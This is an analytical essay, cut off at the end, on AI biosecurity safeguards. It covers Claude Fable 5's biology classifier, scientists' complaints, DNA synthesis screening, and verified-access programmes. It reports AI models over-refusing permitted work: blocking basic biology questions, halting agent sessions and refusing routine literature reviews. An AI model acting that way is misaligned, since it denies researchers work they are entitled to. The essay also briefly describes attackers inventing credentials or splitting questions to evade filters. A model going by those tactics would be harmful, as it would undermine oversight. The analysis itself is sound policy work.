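The main objection to Fable 5 at launch was that it blocked clearly harmless questions. The Verge found in June 2026 that the model was diverting basic biology questions. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) covered the problem the day after the launch, although "refuses" was a little unfair because Opus 4.8 usually took over. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the blocking became a running joke. Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

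Anthropic replied that it had expected this. Dianne Penn, a product manager there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It also pointed out that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The argument about delay is convincing for the launch period. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which answered most of their blocked questions anyway. Releasing it gave programmers and financial analysts a stronger model sooner. Biologists lost some time to interruptions, but they didn't lose a tool they would otherwise have had.

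The 95% figure is much weaker evidence, because it covers users in every field. If 3% of sessions involved biology, Fable 5 could divert all of them and more than 95% of all sessions would still run without a fallback, provided it diverted little else. A biologist would want to know how often the classifier interrupts biologists.

The August update came only two months after the launch and addressed most of the complaint about basic questions. By Anthropic's figures, about 15% of the earlier biology fallbacks would remain. Anthropic has not said how many of those involve basic questions and how many involve professional questions it intends to block.

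That distinction also affects how Anthropic counts errors. It defines a false positive as a block on content outside the area the classifier is supposed to cover. Virology is inside that area, so when a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate virology question and Fable passes it to Opus 5, the classifier has worked as intended, even though the researcher would call it a mistake. Anthropic says biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. This may well be true under that definition, but the rate excludes legitimate questions like the researcher's.

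The argument about delay also does not justify the professional restrictions six months later. Their justification has to be the danger of giving everyone Fable's full biological abilities, so it depends partly on how much weaker Opus 5 is.

### How much weaker the fallback model is

Opus 5 is nearly as strong as Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, on questions about known virology. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories, and the experts who took it averaged 22%. Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55% on the current version, while Opus 5 led 59% to 56% on the older one. These scores reflect the models' underlying abilities, and the public version of Opus 5 has its own filters. Still, a block that moves a routine virology question from one of these models to the other cannot withhold much knowledge.

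The models are also close on one kind of protein design. In a 24-hour test of designing binders from scratch, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%, and the older Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Anthropic still sends Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, but the result shows that a supposedly weaker series of models can catch up quickly. A developer that relies on fallback has to keep checking that the second model is less dangerous.

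The gap looks larger for open-ended research, which is closer to what worries Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan a research project with Mythos 5.2. Some teams worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for earlier reports written with Opus 5.5. However, no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans were not ready to carry out.

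These results support restricting advanced design and open-ended research more than restricting routine virology. Opus 5 may give nearly as good an answer to someone who needs help with a failing virus culture, whether that person is a researcher or an attacker.

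## The case for answering most biology questions and relying on other controls

If a weaker model answers routine virology questions almost as well as a stronger one, blocking the stronger one's answers slows virologists down and keeps little from an attacker. Critics of broad blocking therefore want the assistant to refuse only requests that are clearly about causing harm and answer nearly everything else. A related argument is that protection works best where people turn knowledge into physical material, for instance at the companies that make DNA to order.

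The two arguments fit together well, but they mostly come from different people. Scientists who complain about refusals rarely mention DNA suppliers, and most specialists who want tighter control of DNA also want safeguards in the models.

### Who a filter blocks

Almost everyone who asks an assistant about biology is a student, patient, clinician or scientist. Anthropic counted five potential weapons-related cases in nine months, which gives some idea of how rare the exceptions are, although it may have missed others.

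When dangerous requests are very rare, even an accurate filter will block mostly legitimate ones. Using hypothetical figures, suppose one biology request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It would block about 50,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one it stopped. With a tenth of the false positives, it would still block about 5,000.

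Broad blocking may stop work that would have saved lives, so defending it takes more than showing that one catastrophe outweighs 50,000 wasted afternoons. If a vaccine would prevent 500 deaths a day and refusals delay it by ten days, 5,000 people die. To save more lives than that, the block would have to lower the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by more than one in 200. A reduction of one in 35,000 was enough when the block only wasted ten hours for each of a million scientists.

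Ten days is probably too high an estimate of the delay for most vaccines, because laboratory tests and manufacturing take up much of the schedule and a scientist who is refused can try another model. Delays to diagnostic tests and sequence analysis are more plausible, since more of that work happens on a computer. The scientists who have complained publicly mostly describe losing time and giving up on tools. It is reasonable to worry that refusals lead to deaths, but nobody has measured how many.

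Refusals may also weaken defences against an attack. Most people who ask how a virus escapes immunity design vaccines against it, and slowing their work would make an attack more damaging.

### What scientists report

The first-hand accounts are anecdotes from people who chose to complain. Many of these people are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they asked. Their accounts can show what kinds of work a filter interrupts, but not how often it does so.

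*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes one of the better-documented refusals. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked for a literature review on a soap-like compound that laboratories use to remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes an infection easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Quick gave Opus 5's report 75% and the open models' reports between 60% and 85%. This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers.

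Constantinides and Quick also found Claude's safeguards erratic. Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of sequence, and a basic concept in bioinformatics), but in the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Such a filter annoys beginners without withholding the more sensitive material.

OpenAI's users have similar complaints. In a 2026 thread on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one researcher describes relying on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline, but it stopped and displayed a warning about biological research. Another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread. A third asked whether infected cells become more acidic as a virus multiplies, and suspects that the words "virus" and "replication" triggered the filter.

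Comments in the same thread suggest that the restrictions most affect researchers without a well-funded institution. In its warning, OpenAI invites eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, a programme with looser safeguards, but several users say they cannot get it because they have personal accounts. A virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account and no budget for one. An immunology student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal subscription, reports being limited in half of their work. The researcher who started the thread expects the restrictions to be especially hard on scientists in Brazil and other countries where software, computing power and laboratory supplies are already scarce. If an outbreak begins in one of these countries, local scientists may have weaker tools than scientists elsewhere.

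LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describing the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Few of these critics want to abolish safeguards, however. The researcher who started the OpenAI thread accepts them for "genuinely dangerous biological applications" but objects that the filter cannot distinguish these from ordinary academic work.

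### How synthesis screening works

An attacker who learns biology from an AI assistant still has to obtain or make a pathogen or toxin, and modern biological work often begins with an order for synthetic DNA or RNA. A check on that order works the same way whether the customer learned biology from an assistant, a textbook or a doctoral supervisor.

The customer sends the supplier a sequence, and software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. After reviewing a match, the supplier's screening team can fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and report it. US government guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer.

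Private companies began screening DNA orders before governments required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus and showed that made-to-order DNA was a dual-use technology. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for screening sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The first federal guidance came in 2010 and was voluntary.

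Edward You, who helped prepare that guidance for the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group asked what people were ordering and with what intent. It made good progress on the first question but much less on the second. He would now invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors. AI developers also have difficulty judging intent, although a DNA supplier can at least examine a delivery address and a payment record.

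### The US national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test the screeners against them.

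The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- These suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
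- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers.

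The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. At the end of November 2026, CITI Program was still advising institutions on how to prepare for the purchasing deadlines. A developer that loosened its safeguards today because of the new policy would be relying on checks that are not yet fully in place.

Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, describes how several biosecurity experts welcomed new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make DNA harder to misuse, but also to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Moving a control out of the chatbot therefore still leaves scientists with some of the burden.

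### What synthesis screening leaves uncovered

The policy's largest gap is that it applies only to buyers with federal funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. In a 2024 podcast transcribed by Podchaser, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA were federally funded. That is good coverage of ordinary science, but an attacker may well be in the other quarter.

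Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen every order, and Esvelt hopes they will. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that careful companies already compete with those that skip it. The White House could also revise the policy at any time, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Endy doubts that the agency will have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

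Congress could close part of the gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 4 February 2026 (NTI, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, 2026), and the House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. Some biotechnologists oppose this kind of law. *America Can’t Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026) argues that the legislation AI companies are pushing for would harm the US biotechnology industry and benefit China.

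The rules also apply only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep their American customers. That could happen faster than a treaty, but the incentive would have little effect on suppliers with no American customers.

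Some gaps are technical. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages trade-ins and buybacks for the many already in laboratories. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. In discussing S. 3741, NTI reports a further concern that AI tools could soon design working biological agents whose sequences match nothing on a list, so screeners would also need to predict what a sequence does.

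Even supporters of screening describe it as unfinished. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to get their material cheaply and easily.

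### Laboratory rules

Laboratories are another place to intervene. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described accountability for researchers, institutions and funders as one of three principles behind the July 2026 US policy on high-risk research. But this policy also depends on federal funding, and people running a secret laboratory would not report it.

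GovAI proposes a central registry of AI-related accidents and near misses, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. It also proposes that insurers, funders and investors consider a laboratory's biosafety before backing it. These measures could catch careless work that no chatbot filter would detect, such as a legitimate experiment in a badly run laboratory.

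GovAI calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence but says that it cannot replace measures aimed at deliberate attacks. It does not present biosafety measures as a reason for loosening restrictions on AI models. Its first priority is to make biosafety certification a condition of access to models with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities, which would add a check before scientists could use the strongest models.

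### Restricting sensitive data

Another proposal is to limit the data that AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two specialised biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. This suggests that access to such data matters, at least for this kind of model.

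The proposal sorts data into five tiers. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on altered versions of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains. Controls increase with each tier, from monitored access through identity checks to approval of each use. For the top two tiers, researchers would run their software on the data inside a secure computer system, and only checked results could leave.

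Bloomfield and colleagues considered the burden on scientists. An independent board would write specific rules, and researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives. The rules would also apply to all scientists, whoever funds them, which would avoid the main gap in the synthesis policy.

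So far this is only a proposal. It covers newly created data, so anything already public would stay public. It also needs every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules, and it assumes that experimental measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will replicate and spread. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to revise the tiers.

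Data controls also do little to settle how a general assistant should answer questions. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says the concern is specialised models trained on genetic data, which outsiders can train further on whatever is freely available, rather than ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have the sensitive data, but not through anonymous posting online. An assistant that had never seen such data could still explain published papers and help with laboratory problems.

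*Biological Smoke Detectors*, an OODA Loop opinion article, opposes restricting AI's access to biological data. It argues that such restrictions are based on a misunderstanding of both the threat and the technology, and that they distract from defences that would also work against natural pandemics.

### Countermeasures

Vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests and prepared hospitals reduce the harm from an outbreak, whatever its cause. Gronvall regards DNA screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness. Preparation might also deter attackers, since a weapon is less attractive if its target can contain the disease quickly.

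*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures from RAND, a research organisation, including preparedness, managing access to sensitive information, making weapons materials harder to obtain and looking for early signs of misuse. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, says that most dangerous thresholds in AI biology have not yet been crossed, but calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Guerra also supports large public projects to produce biological data, with tighter controls on access to the datasets most open to misuse.

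Countermeasures do not prevent the first infections, though, and they help only if someone notices the outbreak in time. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers US outbreak detection too reactive. A country that relied on countermeasures instead of refusals would accept some deaths before its response began.

### Whether outside controls could replace refusals

AI companies already support some outside controls. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of US companies that make DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the signatories, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text. The letter did not commit any signatory to fewer refusals, and Anthropic kept its restrictions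 on virology.

Defenders of strict safeguards can argue that two imperfect barriers are much better than one. If a model's safeguards stop nine in ten attackers and DNA screening independently stops nine in ten of the rest, only one in 100 gets past both. Removing either barrier raises that to one in ten. Real barriers are less independent than this, because a skilled scientist with a respectable employer might pass both checks. DNA screening also misses anyone who steals a natural pathogen instead of ordering DNA.

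Most critics, however, want to narrow the first barrier rather than remove it. If a narrower filter stopped eight attackers in ten instead of nine, two in 100 would get past both barriers, and far fewer scientists would lose their work. Whether that is a good trade depends on the real figures, which nobody knows, and on whether blocked users can get the same answer from an open-weight model, as Quick did.

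The outside controls are most reassuring for requests that are several steps away from any physical material, such as summarising a paper, proofreading a manuscript or explaining how a laboratory prepares patient samples. Refusing these requests gives little protection even if DNA screening is weak. The controls are less reassuring for help with designing a new agent, because its sequence might not match anything on a screener's list. A developer could reasonably allow the first kind of request now and keep restricting design help until screeners can judge what an unfamiliar sequence does.

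Model safeguards can also be changed faster than government policy. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained its classifier in weeks, while the US government took 16 years to move from voluntary screening guidance to a policy with independent checks and penalties.

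## The case for giving verified experts fewer restrictions

DNA screening offers the least protection when someone misuses help with biological design, and some vaccine and drug researchers need help that looks very similar. Narrowing the filter that blocks such requests does not fully solve these researchers' problem, because someone posing as a vaccine researcher can send the same request. Under verified access, the developer checks a user's identity, institution and purpose, then loosens the safeguards for that user. Supporters argue that the decision to answer should depend on evidence about the requester as well as the text of the request, because that evidence can often settle whether an answer is safe when the text cannot.

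### Evidence about the requester

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer has to know this, but someone who wanted a virus to escape the immune system would also be interested and might phrase the question identically.

Asking users to explain themselves helps only a little, because anyone can claim to work for a vaccine company. Developers train models to take such claims into account, and attackers exploit this by inventing believable backgrounds. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would also take it away from vaccine designers, and is hard to do without damaging the model's other abilities. Wybitul therefore wants developers to rely on facts that someone other than the user has confirmed, such as the user's identity, job at a known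 institution or government certification.

A user who has shown a passport knows that investigators could trace a dangerous request to them. An employer with a biosafety officer and a review committee probably also has a working safety cabinet, which the assistant cannot check for itself. The developer can also compare later requests with the user's stated purpose, and ask why if a laboratory that signed up to develop flu tests starts asking about toxins.

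Suppose 100,000 people regularly ask dual-use virology questions and ten of them mean harm (these figures are invented). Loosening the safeguards for everyone would help all ten. Suppose the developer instead loosened them only for people who passed a check, and 60,000 honest users and one attacker passed. Honest users would then get about 60% of the benefit, and nine of the ten attackers would get none. That seems a good trade, but about 40,000 honest people would gain nothing, and the attacker who passed might be the most skilled of the ten.

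### How the access-control framework works

Wybitul proposes a system modeled on the access controls in computer security that determine which users may open which files. The developer would refuse borderline requests by default, and users could unlock categories of knowledge by proving something about themselves.

The developer would first work with specialists to sort a field into categories by risk. Biosafety levels and the rules on dual-use research are a starting point, but they mostly cover whole organisms or broad types of experiment. Working with a dangerous pathogen takes many separate pieces of knowledge, from buying supplies to running specialised equipment, and most of these also have harmless uses. The specialists would rate each piece by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by listing the precursors of chemical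 weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

Next, the developer chooses a check for each category. In Wybitul's illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Commercial identity checks cost a one-time fee of less than $2 per user. They would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. For the highest category, the developer could accept the certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

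The system then has to notice when an answer falls into a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

- **Separate models.** The developer trains one model without the sensitive knowledge and another with it, and sends each user to the right one. Nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned, but covering every combination of categories could take dozens of models.
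- **Expert modules.** A single model keeps its virology knowledge in a small separate part. When that part switches on, the system checks the user's permissions. An attacker who stopped it from switching on would also lose the knowledge. Nobody had built this when Wybitul proposed it.
- **Filters.** A classifier outside the model checks the answer, as many developers' classifiers already do. Developers can change filters quickly, but a filter has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it checks and may miss a disguised answer.

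Finally, if the answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and names the check the user would need to pass. If the classification is doubtful, the system can let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and review the answer before the user sees it. Users who repeatedly break the rules could face tighter limits.

The framework is also meant to stop people from splitting a dangerous question into several ordinary-looking ones. A filter that judges each question separately may let them all through. If borderline questions require a certificate, an attacker needs a legitimate or stolen one as well as clever wording.

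Companies have since adopted simple versions of two of these methods. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters, while OpenAI offers a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, only to approved organisations. Both approaches are much coarser than Wybitul's scheme, in which a user could qualify for one category and not another.

### When verification costs honest users nothing

Developers can use verification to give experts answers they would otherwise refuse, or to restrict answers they now give everyone. The first use is easy to defend because users who decline the check get the same refusal as before, and those who pass get an answer. Safety need not suffer if the check keeps out nearly all attackers. Wybitul assumes that developers can make checks this strict but does not test that assumption.

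Restricting answers that anyone can now get places some burden on honest users. Wybitul thinks this burden is justified in pathogen biology, and estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that a check on every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one of Anthropic's existing filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

Like Anthropic's 95% figure for Fable sessions, this estimate covers users in every field, but almost all of the burden falls on people who study pathogens. How fair verification is to them depends on the process for getting verified. A virologist with the right certificate would fill in one form, while one whose country issues no such certificate could lose an assistant they already use.

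### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has several programmes with similar names. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. The programme followed ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It gives approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas after reviewing their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. It still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks, applies its ordinary usage policies and monitors for abuse.

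OpenAI's public form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out detailed terms for the programme that users on the company's forum complained about. The programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission.

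Possible uses include vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public health, biosafety and biosecurity, regulatory work and supervised teaching. But each organisation may do only what its approved application describes. A laboratory approved for diagnostics would have to tell OpenAI if it moved into vaccine design.

OpenAI passes much of the monitoring to the customer organisation. The form covers channels for reporting misconduct, a named person who oversees how staff use the programme, and measures against insiders who might abuse their access, such as background checks where appropriate. Organisations must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the organisation covers OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

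OpenAI directs organisations to GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026, if they need its most capable biology model. In May it added a programme for people building defences. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their tools. It is looking for projects in areas such as early detection, DNA screening and epidemic modelling. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and mission-driven companies can apply from anywhere.

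At the same time, OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to selected US government agencies and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. It named several of the organisations it was working with:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, so that it can catch new designs that match nothing on a list
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which combines AI, simulation and laboratory tests to develop possible medical countermeasures
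- the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging threats
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine to 100 days and was working on the Ebola outbreak

These are credible users, and Fourth Eon is working on one of the main technical gaps in DNA screening. At launch, though, they could describe only their plans. Fourth Eon's chief scientist was "excited to test" the model, and Livermore was still examining how it could help. Their statements show that serious institutions think the access is worth having, but not that it has produced better defences.

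### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic began later, after Fable's broad biology block had made the need for exceptions obvious. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic called it the Life Sciences Verification Program in its September announcement of Claude Mythos 5.1.

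Anthropic designed the programme for people in life sciences research and development. Participants use Mythos with biology safeguards adjusted for professional work. All its other safeguards stay in place, so approval for biology should not, for example, unlock help with hacking. Participants also avoid the switch to a weaker model that interrupts virologists using Fable.

At first, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, including those using it for cybersecurity. The company said it was working with the government to add more US and foreign partners as quickly as possible. Life-science researchers can now apply for the newer Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic still describes the users as a set of vetted organisations. It doesn't name any of the biology participants in its September announcement or on the current product page.

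Participants also give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offers these models. A month of records could reveal patterns that no single question would, such as a dangerous question split into harmless-looking parts. Keeping these records also means that the company holds a laboratory's unpublished ideas.

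Anthropic's answer to the privacy problem is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated checks still run, but the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Hospitals and drug companies will probably prefer this, but the review would be less reassuring if the person misusing the model worked for the organisation doing it. The system was still not generally available when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers continue with existing agreements under which it keeps none of their data, but it mentions no such exception for biologists.

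### Google DeepMind's partnerships

Google DeepMind instead works through partnerships. In July 2026 it launched a "bioresilience" initiative with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company in the same corporate group. The initiative gives trusted researchers Google DeepMind's latest AI systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures (Google DeepMind, 2026). Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers.

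Google Cloud describes another programme that gives all 17 US national laboratories accelerated access to DeepMind's tools. The first tool is AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps researchers develop hypotheses.

Early access to a tool is different from access with looser safeguards. A national laboratory could have AI co-scientist months before anyone else, and it could still decline the same virology questions. Google's programmes clearly help some defenders, but they are not directly equivalent to the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes, which are meant to relax restrictions for particular users.

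### How the terms compare

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives | Oversight | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | OpenAI monitors for abuse | Weaponization and other acute risks |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Main models for approved biology work | Customer oversees staff and reports misuse within 24 hours | Anything outside the approved application |
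| OpenAI Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide building defensive tools | Free use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Controls not itemised at launch | No list at launch |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers, with US organisations admitted first | Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research | 30-day record of prompts and answers by default | Everything its other safeguards cover |

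None of these descriptions gives an expiry date for approval. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access, an organisation must report changes to its application and supply more documents whenever OpenAI asks. Someone has to remember to do this, but postdoctoral researchers move on, grants end, and the person who filled in the form may leave. University biosafety committees deal with this by limiting how long an approval lasts, to three years at most under the draft NIH policy. A fixed renewal date would give AI developers the same protection with modest paperwork. High-risk projects could come up for renewal sooner than a team's routine work, because a risky experiment can change direction in weeks.

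The programmes also differ in how precisely they define the permitted work. The Trusted Access terms limit each organisation to the activities in its application, so a request for anything else is a warning sign even if the subject is harmless. Anthropic describes its looser safeguards only as suited to professional research and development. This broad description gives a laboratory more freedom to follow an unexpected result, but it leaves outsiders unsure which requests the safeguards still block.

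### Who gets left out

The most serious objection to verified access is that it favours people who already have powerful institutions behind them. The virologist in Taiwan and the American immunology student who complained on OpenAI's forum are both doing legitimate work, and they are among the people who could benefit most from an assistant because they have fewer expert colleagues to ask.

Small organisations may struggle to meet OpenAI's terms. A large university has lawyers who can judge the promise to cover OpenAI's costs, and it probably already runs background checks, but a four-person laboratory may have neither. An independent researcher cannot divide sensitive duties among several people. The form asks applicants to tick the statements that apply to them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would reject a small organisation that left some boxes empty.

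OpenAI lets organisations apply without an existing account, so the Taiwanese virologist's university would not need to be a customer already. Someone with the authority to sign for the university would still have to agree to the terms, and somebody would have to pay.

Nationality is a separate barrier. Anthropic worked with the US government and enrolled US organisations first. The government's involvement may improve the vetting, since officials can probably learn things about applicants that a company can't, but it also gives the US influence over who can use the model. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 while US export controls applied to it, and restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A foreign public health agency that came to depend on such a model could lose it during an outbreak because of a decision it had no say in.

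Even a purely technical standard can exclude legitimate researchers. Wybitul recognises that requiring biosafety certificates could do this, because they are not available everywhere, and proposes that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. Manual approval is sensible for a few hundred applicants but would be slow and expensive for tens of thousands. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which covers specialised biological software, likewise says that platforms hosting such tools should maintain equity as well as match restrictions to risk.

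The developers have partly addressed the problem of access. Rosalind Biodefense is open worldwide and free to those it accepts, which removes two of the largest barriers for teams building defensive tools. It does little for a virologist who only needs help with a failing culture. Anthropic says it plans to open its programme to the wider life-science community and to international partners, but it has given no date.

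Anthropic has also made its ordinary models cheaper for scientists. It is offering 10,000 places on a plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories around the world, with standard places free for a year, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But the offer doesn't change the restrictions, so biologists and chemists on the plan can still use only the Opus models for their professional work. That limit matters more for open-ended research than for routine virology, where Opus is nearly as good as Mythos.

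Companies also have a lot of discretion over who has access. OpenAI can suspend or end Trusted Access as it sees fit, without a refund, and its terms mention no appeal. An AI company needs to be able to act quickly if it suspects misuse, but a researcher who loses access halfway through a project should at least be able to ask someone else to review the decision. AI developers could adopt the decision deadlines and neutral appeals body that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

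Giving verified experts their own version of a model can also hurt people who never apply for it. Once the best-connected scientists have that version, the developer hears fewer complaints from influential users about what the public version blocks, and may leave the public filter broader than necessary. Developers could guard against this by publishing how often the filter stops unverified biologists and continuing to narrow it for everyone.

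The biology programme could include more people by adding a lower level of access, similar to one in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, that programme has three levels, and individuals with ordinary paid subscriptions can apply for one of them. The biology programme could require an identity check for moderately sensitive questions and a full institutional review for help with advanced design. Anthropic already checks that the scientists who register for its free plan lead a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution. That check is weak evidence that someone should get help redesigning a virus, but it might be enough for a question about preparing patient samples.

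## How much an assistant adds to the danger of misuse

Much of the argument over safeguards is about uplift, meaning how much an assistant adds to what an attacker could do without it. Safeguards slow scientists down, and they prevent almost no harm if an attacker could learn nearly all the same things elsewhere. But if the assistant makes an attack much more likely to succeed, even a crude safeguard may be worth having. Researchers have tried to measure uplift in three ways.

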